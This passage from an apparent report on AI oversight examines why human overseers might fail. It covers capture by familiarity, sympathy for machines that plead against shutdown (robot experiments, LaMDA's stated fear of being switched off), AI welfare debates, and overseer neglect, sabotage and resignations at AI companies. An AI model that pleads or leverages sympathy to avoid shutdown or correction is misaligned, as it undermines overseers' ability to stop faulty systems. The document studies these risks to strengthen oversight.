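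On these assumptions, a person who is wrong in eight or nine disagreements out of ten would still be right about four of the six questions in every hundred that the AI gets wrong. She could easily conclude that she is no longer needed, which would be accurate if she cannot tell which four they are, but exaggerated if she can.

None of these studies followed overseers as a system overtook them, so the effect on their morale is uncertain. Some of the graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops felt useless within 20 minutes, and overseers who feel that way might stop voicing their doubts. But people who feel threatened may resist. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to bet on the model against someone else than against themselves, which suggests that people may be more averse to an algorithm that could replace them. MIT also reports that people are keener on AI in countries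 with lower unemployment. As a system's lead over its overseers grows, those who feel useless will probably override it less often, while those who fear for their jobs may override it more, even when it is right.

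## Siding with the system: familiarity, empathy and moral concern

An overseer who sides with an AI may protect it even when she knows it is wrong, because she has come to share its outlook or cares what happens to it. This differs from deference, in which she believes the AI is probably right. Most of the evidence comes from people who were not overseeing AI, such as bank supervisors who were too lenient with banks and students who would not switch off a pleading robot.

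### How inspectors come to think like the inspected

Capture is the process by which inspectors come to serve or think like those they inspect. The traditional explanation is self-interest. An inspector might go easy on a company because she hopes to work there, or because her agency depends on it for money. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that inspectors can also come to favour an industry without expecting anything in return. He wanted to explain why American agencies spent much of the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis giving banks the looser rules they asked for. He describes three influences:

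- Identity: people more readily accept the views of those they see as members of their own group.
- Status: people more readily accept the views of those they look up to, even on subjects where the status is irrelevant.
- Relationships: people more readily accept the views of those they know and will meet again.

Kwak describes a visit by a new consumer protection agency to a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's other regulator. Kwak also quotes a blogger who met Treasury officials in 2009 and left with more sympathy for them, although the guests at these meetings received nothing of value except cookies.

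Familiarity can change an honest inspector's conclusions by changing how much she believes what she hears. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 20% chance that a bank's new practice is harmful, and the bank then gives her a convincing explanation. She believes that banks can convincingly explain 90% of harmless practices and 60% of harmful ones. The chance that the practice is harmful is now

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

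After years of working with these bankers, she might come to think that they could convincingly explain only 10% of harmful practices, because they would rarely defend something they knew to be bad. The same explanation would then lower her estimate of the chance that the practice is harmful to about 3%. If she investigates whenever that chance is above 10%, she would have investigated the practice as a newcomer but would now let it pass, sincerely believing that the evidence had persuaded her.

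### Timid supervisors at the New York Fed

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a business professor and former banker, what it should learn from the financial crisis. He spent the summer studying the question with eight of its senior vice presidents. One supervisor told them, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote to the report. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed secret recordings and a culture clash* (2014), he said he refused when senior officers asked him to remove it.

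That remark is one person's impression, and Beim's own conclusion was more limited. *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to a Senate committee, distinguishes strong capture, in which regulators give companies benefits they want, such as protection from competitors, from weak capture, in which regulators fail to enforce rules the companies dislike. Beim had found a great deal of weak capture but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. Deference made its supervisors look less hard for problems and follow up less forcefully on the ones they found.

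Beim mostly blames career incentives rather than a shared outlook. Staff got ahead by agreeing with their superiors, and he believes all bright mid-career regulators have some hope of a better-paid job in the industry. He mentions a senior supervisor who told colleagues he would press Goldman Sachs hard, was timid when the moment came, and later joined a different financial company. This case fits Beim's explanation but doesn't show what the supervisor was thinking at the time.

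Supervisors also needed bankers to help them understand the banks. Around 1980, when Beim was a banker, New York Fed officials asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. After several hours they still had only an elementary understanding. Regulators can demand figures, but they need bankers to explain what the figures mean. Beim thinks bankers explain less to people who confront them.

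The evidence that familiarity itself leads inspectors to side with the people they inspect is fairly weak. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture caused a regulator's decision, because a regulator who accepts an industry's argument may simply have found it convincing. He relies partly on experiments about groups, including one in which trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned at random. This is good evidence that belonging to a group affects trust, but the trainees were not inspecting one another.

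Contact with an industry also doesn't always lead to capture. Kwak notes that people often cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as one that industry has not captured, perhaps because those who join it already want to protect the environment. And people tend to look for capture only after something has gone wrong. Carpenter and Moss write in *Introduction* that observers seemed to find it everywhere after the financial crisis and a series of oil spills and mine explosions. Inspectors who were just as friendly with an industry that had no disasters would have drawn little attention.

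### From bankers to AI systems

Although an AI system can't offer its overseer a job, its developer can, so an outside tester who hopes to work there has the motive that Beim describes. Overseers who already work for the developer belong to the same organization as the people who built the system, so they may identify with the system's success from their first day.

Beim's point about information also applies to AI. A person who supervises a coding agent often relies on the agent's account of what it did and why, much as the New York Fed relied on bankers. If working with the agent for months makes her readier to believe its explanations, she will investigate fewer of them, like the supervisor in the example. But she has less need to be polite than a bank supervisor does, because an agent will usually keep answering questions however many of its mistakes she has flagged, while bankers may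 become less forthcoming after a confrontation.

Researchers have not established whether long experience with an AI makes overseers more likely to side with it. Experience also teaches overseers where a system tends to fail, which should help them catch more faults. Reports that some content moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed don't do much to settle the question, because those moderators adopted the claims without siding with the people who wrote them. A company that rotated its overseers to keep them from getting too close to a system would lose some of their experience, so it would need to know whether that experience does more to bias them or to help them catch faults.

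### A robot that asks to stay on

People can also protect a machine because they feel sorry for it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, with 85 people in Germany, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot.

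The robot was chatty with some participants, telling jokes and talking about its birthday, and businesslike with others, only recording their answers. Afterwards a voice over the loudspeakers told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half of the sessions the robot then begged them not to, adding, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

| | Left on after it objected | Left on when it was silent | Average hesitation after it objected | Average hesitation when it was silent |
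|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty robot | 5 of 21 | None | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike robot | 8 of 22 | 1 | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Both | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

(The hesitation times cover only people who tried to switch the robot off. The split of the 13 comes from Electronics360, and the size of the businesslike group from The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018).)

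The objection clearly made a difference, but with only 43 people in that half of the experiment, the true share who would leave an objecting robot on could be from about 19% to 45%. The difference between the chatty and businesslike robots, 5 against 8, could easily be due to chance.

Participants liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards. But they didn't leave it on more often, and they hesitated for less time when it objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea puzzled people more when it came from a robot that had shown no feelings before. An overseer's fondness for a system may therefore be a poor predictor of whether she would protect it.

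The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason.

| Reason for leaving the robot on | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for it | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Thought the choice was theirs | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Were surprised by its objection | 1 |

About a fifth of those who heard the plea therefore left the robot on at least partly out of pity. Switching it off was optional, and nothing bad would happen if it stayed on. An overseer, by contrast, has a duty to stop a faulty system, and somebody may come to harm if they don't.

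Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied a situation closer to an overseer's. An experimenter told 106 people to switch a robot off when they had finished working with it. At that point the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if they had more positive attitudes to robots or if the request made them tense or uncomfortable. This supports the earlier result but isn't an exact replication. The robot made the request to every participant, so the study can't show how many would have left it on anyway.

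### Robots that people switched off

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a puzzle game for eight minutes with a robot cat that suggested moves. The participants knew that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to do so, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All 38 participants with usable results turned it off, though nobody pressed them to.

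They took much longer when the robot had been clever and pleasant.

| Average time to switch the robot off | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave intelligent advice | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Gave poor advice | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Bartneck and colleagues warn that the groups were small, with 8 to 11 people each. If the times are roughly right, sympathy could still matter where an overseer has to act fast. A 20-second delay might be too long for someone watching an agent delete files, but would make no difference to someone reviewing yesterday's conversations.

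A third of the participants in Őrsi and colleagues' 2024 experiment spared the robot, but none of the 38 in Bartneck and colleagues' 2007 experiment did. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If each person had a one-in-three chance of refusing, the probability that all 38 would comply is about one in five million. The timing of the instruction may have mattered, because Bartneck's participants heard it just before the robot's plea, while Őrsi's heard it before starting work. The experiments also used different tasks, so this is only a guess, but a clear and recent instruction might help overseers act despite their sympathy.

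People obeyed even harsher instructions in other experiments by Bartneck. Horstmann and colleagues describe one in which every participant gave a robot what they thought were the strongest electric shocks available, and another in which every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer. Those who gave the shocks were visibly uncomfortable, but their feeling for the robot did not stop them.

A machine doesn't need a face or a voice to arouse such feelings. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to watch them sort screws for about two minutes. When the arm lost power and collapsed, 17 of 20 described this in negative terms, mostly as a kind of death. When it slowly folded itself up first, only 3 of 20 did. The experiment measured how people saw the shutdown, not whether they would refuse to carry it out. In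 the initial results of *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues similarly found that how humanlike a robot looked did not significantly change how people behaved when it protested.

Giving in to a machine's protest can be the right choice. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz see such protests as a way to make people behave more ethically, which could be useful when somebody orders a robot to do something wrong. But a system may evoke an overseer's sympathy whether or not its behaviour deserves protection.

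### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, is the best-known case of an AI tester who took a system's side. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, the company's conversational AI, for discriminatory and hateful language. After long conversations with it about religion, rights and personhood, he became convinced that it was sentient, or able to feel. In one exchange LaMDA produced a statement that it was deeply afraid of being switched off.

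In April 2022, Lemoine sent his managers a document making the case, and they rejected it. He then looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and contacted Congress about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, the Washington Post published his story, and he posted an edited transcript of the conversations. Google dismissed him in July and called his claims wholly unfounded.

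The transcript was weak evidence that LaMDA had feelings. The system had learned from human writing and dialogue, in which people often say they are afraid to die, so it would probably produce such statements whether or not it felt anything. But a mistaken belief about sentience doesn't make somebody a bad tester, and there is no public evidence that Lemoine concealed a fault or stopped looking for faults. In a 2023 Newsweek article, he described putting the system under emotional pressure until it broke Google's rule against giving religious advice.

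Blake Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before running experiments on it. If Google had agreed, this could have weakened oversight by letting the system refuse tests meant to find its faults. But he made the request openly, so Google could consider it and refuse. The effect would have been worse if he had quietly skipped tests that he thought LaMDA would dislike.

### Grief for retired models

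Many people care about AI systems without claiming they are sentient. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. That summer, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for a retired Anthropic model.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied such losses in five online communities for people with AI companions. In a random sample of 500 posts, 10% discussed the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. People who thought of their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who thought a change could be undone often got stuck trying to fix it. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed more at peace with it.

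People in these communities could experience even a safety measure as a loss. Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and users called their companions "lobotomized". After a teenager's suicide, Character.AI, another companion service, stopped people under 18 from chatting freely with its characters, and some users were also very upset. An overseer this attached to a system might hesitate to report its faults.

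But these communities attract people with unusually strong attachments, and their members chose the AI for company. Overseers mainly interact with a system to look for its faults, and may read the output of thousands of conversations without taking part in any. Attachment is more likely among overseers who talk with a system for hours, like Lemoine and the testers who told OpenAI's voice mode they would miss it.

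Some evidence about professionals comes from a 2013 study in which Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American military bomb disposal specialists who worked with robots. Some named their robots and felt sad or angry when an explosion destroyed one, but they said this did not affect their work. They may have been right, since sending a robot towards a bomb keeps a person away from it. But people are often reluctant to admit hesitating, and the interviews did not measure the specialists' decisions.

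### Whether AI systems have welfare

A system has welfare if things can go well or badly for it. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have welfare in the near future. They do not claim that any system already does. Several leading scientific theories link consciousness to particular ways of processing information that computers might also use. Nobody knows which theory is right, so Long and colleagues think it would be reckless to treat the chance of AI welfare as zero. They want companies to look for signs of consciousness in their systems and prepare policies in case they find any.

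Others think the chance is very low or that the question is a distraction. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a computer could imitate it perfectly without feeling anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that there was no evidence of conscious AI, and that developers should avoid building systems that appear conscious because people would start to demand rights for them. Long and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also warn against taking a chatbot's statements about its feelings at face value and against attributing welfare to systems that have none.

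They also agree that concern for AI could conflict with controlling it. In 2025 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warned that people who believe AI is conscious may become unwilling to shut it down. Also that year, Long, Sebo and Toni Sims argued that if AI systems have welfare, then confining them, watching them constantly, altering them and shutting them down might wrong them, even when safety requires it.

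Some policies can reduce this conflict. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If the company only withdraws a model from use, a tester has less reason to worry that a bad report will lead to the model's permanent destruction. Such a promise does not settle whether retraining could harm a model.

### Open concern and hidden faults

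An overseer who tells her managers that a test might be cruel is doing her job, even if they decide she is wrong. So is one who openly refuses to run it, because her managers can then change the test or find somebody else. Her concern harms oversight if it leads her to hide a fault or hold back from intervening while everybody thinks she is still checking.

Suppose that catching a fault is worth 100 points and each report uses staff time worth 5 points. An overseer should then report anything with more than a 5% chance of being a fault. Now suppose she believes that every report leads to retraining, and that retraining has a 10% chance of doing the system 200 points of harm. She counts that expected harm as another 20 points against each report, so she reports only when the chance of a fault is above 25%. Her managers would not hear about cases where the chance is between 5% and 25%.

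If her figures are right, 25% might be the better threshold, but nobody else can check them or knows that she is using them. If her managers already consider the system's welfare before they retrain it, the harm is counted twice. Reporting the suspected fault doesn't oblige them to retrain the system, and she can say in the same report why she thinks retraining would be wrong.

There seems to be no documented case of an assigned overseer hiding an AI's faults, or holding back an intervention, out of sympathy for it. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few researchers have looked for it and an overseer who lets a fault pass out of sympathy leaves the same record as one who didn't notice the fault.

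The closest case involves a simple robot. In 2007 the Washington Post reported that an American army colonel had stopped a test he was supervising of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. The robot had lost most of its legs and was still dragging itself forward, and he called the test inhumane. He acted out of sympathy, but he did so openly and was not concealing a fault. The story came from the robot's designer.

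### Powerlessness and "Stockholm syndrome"

Overseers who feel powerless might be more inclined to side with an AI. At the New York Fed, Beim found that officers deferred too much to their superiors and were afraid to speak up, and that the organization as a whole deferred too much to the banks. People who expect no support from their own managers have good reason to avoid conflict with those they inspect. But we can't tell from a single organization whether one problem caused the other, and a culture that prized consensus could have caused both.

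Loneliness at work might have a similar effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research suggesting that people turn to AI companions when other people do not meet their emotional needs. An overseer whose managers never reply to her reports may spend all day with a system that answers at once and thanks her for her corrections. She might come to feel it is on her side. She might just as plausibly stop caring about the system along with the rest of her job, or blame it for making the job dull.

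Lemoine's case gives little support to the idea that powerlessness creates sympathy. He was convinced that LaMDA was sentient before his managers rejected his report, so the rejection can't have caused the belief, though it may have led him to go public. A better test would randomly assign some overseers to receive replies to their reports, then compare how readily the two groups flag faults when they know a flag will lead to retraining.

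"Stockholm syndrome" is a doubtful explanation for why an overseer takes an AI's side. The name comes from a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, where hostages held for six days came to trust their captors more than the police. The psychiatrist Nils Bejerot, who advised the police, treated this as a psychological condition. A 2008 review by M. Namnyak and colleagues found little academic research on it and no accepted criteria for diagnosing it. Kristin Enmark, one of the hostages, has said she was afraid the police would get her killed, which would have been a sensible reason to distrust them.

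The comparison with overseers is weak even if the syndrome exists. An overseer can go home after work, and the AI has not threatened to kill her. The label also names her behaviour without explaining it, the same fault Dekker and Hollnagel found in "complacency". If she has stopped reporting an AI's mistakes, it is more useful to find out whether she believes its explanations too readily, feels sorry for it, thinks retraining would harm it, or has concluded that nobody reads her reports.

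## Resentment of management: withdrawal, sabotage, protest and resignation

An overseer can believe that her work matters and see the AI's faults clearly, yet still check it badly because she is angry with her managers. She may also complain, sign a petition or resign, none of which necessarily makes her checking worse. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from factories and offices, but several public disputes at AI companies in 2026 show how safety staff respond when they lose confidence in the people they work for.

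### Fairness at work

Resentment at work often begins with a sense of unfairness. Psychologists distinguish several kinds:

- Outcomes: whether pay, workload and promotions match what people contribute.
- Procedures: whether managers decide consistently, use accurate information and listen to the people affected.
- Treatment: whether managers are respectful and explain their decisions honestly.

A reviewer's complaint may be about an outcome, such as earning less than a colleague for the same work, or about a procedure, such as being disciplined over an audit score she can't challenge.

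Jason Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies in *Justice at the Millennium* (2001). After they adjusted for imprecise questionnaires, each kind of unfairness correlated at roughly 0.3 with harmful reactions such as theft and retaliation. If unfairness and harm both followed a bell curve, about 60% of the workers who felt less fairly treated than most would also do more harm than most, compared with 40% of the rest. Job performance was more closely related to fair procedures (0.36) than to fair outcomes (0.15). This suggests that giving overseers a say in how their reports are handled could matter more than giving them a raise.

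Many of these studies asked workers about their own behaviour, and people who have stolen from an employer have a reason to remember it as unfair. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) is better evidence that unfairness causes harm. A manufacturer that had lost contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two factories. At one, executives spent about 90 minutes explaining the cut, expressing regret and answering questions. At the other, they announced it in about 15 minutes with little explanation or sympathy. A third factory kept its normal pay.

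Greenberg used missing stock to estimate theft. Theft rose at both factories where pay fell, but much more at the one with the short announcement, and it dropped when full pay returned. Only one factory received each kind of explanation, so something else about the factory with the short announcement, such as harsher supervisors, could have made its workers react more strongly.

In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, Greenberg promised students $5, then decided to pay them $3, and let them take the money from a pile unobserved. They stole less if the experimenter had explained the cut more fully or shown more concern. Either approach could help an employer that has to reject an overseer's recommendation. But Greenberg measured theft, and an employer can't detect an overseer's careless reading by counting what is missing.

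### Leaving, speaking up and giving up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to speak up. In the early 1980s the psychologist Caryl Rusbult, the management researcher Dan Farrell and others added neglect, in which people stay but let their work slide. They also treated loyalty as a separate response, in which people wait patiently for things to improve.

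| Response | What an angry overseer might do | What her managers see |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Resign | An empty post |
| Voice | Complain, sign a petition or contact a regulator | Usually the complaint |
| Loyalty | Keep checking carefully and hope for better | Nothing unusual |
| Neglect | Skim, or stop reporting doubtful cases | Often nothing unusual |

Neglect is especially dangerous for oversight because the work still appears to get done. In a team of ten reviewers who each read 100 conversations a day, if one resigns, 100 conversations go unread and the backlog is obvious by evening. If she instead stays and closes her 100 without reading them, the records still show 1,000 reviewed.

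Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues reported in 1988 that people who had been more satisfied with their jobs and had invested more in them were more likely to speak up and less likely to neglect their work. A loud complaint may therefore come from someone who still cares about the job. The finding fits the theory that people who expect to have control fight for it before they become helpless.

Sabotage doesn't fit neatly into the table. It takes as much initiative as a complaint, but the saboteur usually wants to hide it.

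### What known saboteurs had in common

In 2000 a contractor who had failed to get a job with the council in Maroochy, Australia, used radio equipment to interfere with its sewage system. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. He made pumps fail and blocked alarms that would have reported the failures to the central computer.

The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders in their *Insider Threat Study* (2005). About 85% of the insiders had a grievance beforehand, and a specific event at work, such as a dismissal, triggered 92% of the attacks. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%.

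These figures don't show how likely an angry employee is to commit sabotage, because the researchers studied only known offenders. If ten of a company's 10,000 employees will sabotage it, and all ten are angry, the likelihood still depends on how many of the other 9,990 are angry too.

| | Will commit sabotage | Will not | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a grievance | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
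| Has no grievance | 1 | 6,990 | 0.01% |

Nine of the ten saboteurs have a grievance, and employees with a grievance are about 20 times as likely to commit sabotage as those without one. But a manager who treated every aggrieved employee as a threat would wrongly suspect 3,000 people. If 90% of the harmless employees also had a grievance, having one would not help predict sabotage.

The 85% may also be too high. Investigators tend to look first at people who have quarrelled with their employer, so contented saboteurs may be harder to catch. Offenders can offer a grievance as an excuse, and colleagues may remember an old argument only after an attack. An AI company that watched every unhappy overseer more closely would mostly be watching people who posed no danger, and the extra monitoring might add to their resentment.

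Maureen Ambrose and colleagues (2002) classified workers' own accounts of sabotage and found that injustice was the most common motive. Other workers acted because they felt powerless and wanted some control. But the accounts came only from people who had committed sabotage, and none of this evidence concerns overseers who deliberately let an AI's faults through.

### The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike

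In 1968 PATCO, the new union of American air traffic controllers, protested by telling its members to follow the rules on spacing between aircraft to the letter. This caused long delays, which suggests that controllers had normally been bending the rules to keep traffic moving. An angry overseer who wants to inconvenience her managers can likewise become more careful and refuse to approve anything she hasn't fully read.

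On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay, a shorter working week and better retirement terms. Federal law forbade government employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who had stayed out. Supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military staff kept the system running, with fewer flights.

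The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in December that the air traffic system was operating safely, though it warned about fatigue among the remaining staff. But the government had reduced traffic to what those staff could handle. An AI company that suddenly lost most of its reviewers could do the same only by running less AI or releasing it more slowly. It would also have to wait for replacements to learn the job, and controller staffing took years to recover.

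Replacing the strikers did not remove the causes of their anger. In 1982 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary blamed much of the dispute on the Federal Aviation Administration's rigid management of people, and in 1987 the new workforce voted to form another union. Some of the strikers' demands were about money, so poor management doesn't explain the whole dispute, but the vote suggests that the problem wasn't limited to the people Reagan dismissed.

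### The "snitch patch"

Managers used to rely largely on controllers and supervisors to report when somebody let aircraft get too close. In the 1980s the FAA added software at the centres that handle aircraft in mid-flight, which detected these errors on radar and notified managers automatically. Controllers called it the "snitch patch".

The sharp rise in recorded errors doesn't show that controllers had become worse. If they made 1,000 errors a year and people reported 300, software that caught 90% would triple the recorded number to 900 without any change in safety. If controllers then improved and made only 600 errors, the software would record 540, which is still more than the original 300.

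Controllers resented the software partly because managers could use its findings against them. A controller who made an error could be removed from duty and retrained. Some controllers reportedly left extra space between aircraft to avoid setting the software off. When aircraft fly in a line at the same speed, spacing them six miles apart instead of five means about 17% fewer can pass in a given time. The extra space shifts the controller's threshold for acceptable spacing and reduces capacity, whether or not it makes flying safer.

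Automatic detection also can't find everything managers need to know. Suppose a controller forgets about two aircraft, notices just in time and keeps them 5.1 miles apart. She has broken no spacing rule, so the software doesn't flag the incident, and managers will learn about her lapse only if she tells them. She has less reason to tell them if she thinks they collect errors to punish people. The FAA later introduced a non-punitive reporting scheme. The evidence that the software damaged trust comes mostly from controllers' accounts, and its effect is hard to separate from the bitterness left by the strike.

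Relying on people to report their own errors had problems too. In 2005 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that a radar facility at Dallas–Fort Worth, which lacked automatic detection, had been under-reporting errors. A company that oversees AI would also have to choose between automatic monitoring and self-reporting. If it logged which files its overseers opened, a resentful overseer could open every file without reading it and stop mentioning the mistakes she nearly made.

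### Resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI

The best-known protests by AI company staff in 2026 were mostly about danger to the public, not pay or working conditions. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes seriously enough, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because their rivals would be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

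Coxon was not an overseer. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, according to his post quoted in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip oversight steps. That sounds more like disagreement with a strategy than anger at unfair treatment.

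*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that neither company immediately answered a request for comment. Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan to keep building. Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims.

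David Robinson's job was closer to oversight. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in The Atlantic in October. He also told NPR that OpenAI's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

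Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes parts of the essay that TechCrunch had published. Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared, arguing that this guarantees some failures and that more capable systems can fail more seriously. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error. He conceded that he might have stayed to fight for change, but wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider it.

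Overwork may therefore have made OpenAI staff less likely to speak up, even though they were free to do so. OpenAI replied that it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's account is one person's explanation of his own decision. He had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that he alone decided to speak out.

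Safety staff at Anthropic seem to have felt similar pressure. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who quit in February, said the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

### Petitions and dismissals

Many more people spoke up than resigned. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

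Staff may have changed some of OpenAI's decisions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also said they had helped push the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI said that internal debate was good, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies. Executives were also reacting to safety incidents and a public backlash, so it is unclear how much the researchers achieved.

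AI researchers have influence partly because they are hard to replace. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. Hirschman argued that complaints work better when managers know that people can leave, and few employees can threaten to leave as credibly as these researchers. A contractor who reviews chatbot conversations for an hourly wage can't make that threat as credibly, even if she sees more faults than they do.

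On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. It did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal did. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all three had recently posted about AI safety. At least two worked on safety and alignment. One had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

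*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a report in the Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies and the trust its work depends on. The company also described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

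The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were fair. A company has good reasons to control information about its models, since some of it could help attackers, and criticizing an employer in public doesn't entitle anyone to break its rules. But colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that contacting an outside evaluator is dangerous even when the rules allow it. OpenAI could reduce that risk by explaining what staff may share and with whom, much as the first factory's executives explained the pay cut.

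### Does leaving weaken oversight?

In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that they have reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He was also recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit that aims to build safer AI, so he had an interest in persuading staff to leave.

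Hirschman's own work suggests a case for staying. He noticed that Nigeria's railways did not improve when they lost business to trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, leaving fewer people to complain. If the most worried researchers leave an AI company, the remaining staff may object less. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, said resignations had decimated its staff working on the dangers of advanced AI. Fortune (2024) listed eight who had left, in addition to the two leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, had objected before he resigned. He said he had disagreed with the company's leadership for quite some time before reaching a breaking point (Fortune, 2024).

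People who leave can also strengthen outside checks on AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that the public won't support limits on AI while only the companies can see what their newest systems do. Outside evaluators need people who know how the companies work, and most such people have worked for one. A resignation can also prompt the colleagues who stay to speak up, as Coxon's did.

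The harm from a resignation depends on the replacement and on whether managers were listening to the person who left. If a reviewer finds 80 of a system's 100 serious faults each year and the replacement finds 60, then 20 more faults go undetected each year.

| Share of reports that managers act on | Faults stopped if she stays | Faults stopped by her replacement | Extra faults that get through |
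|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 54 | 18 |
| 10% | 8 | 6 | 2 |

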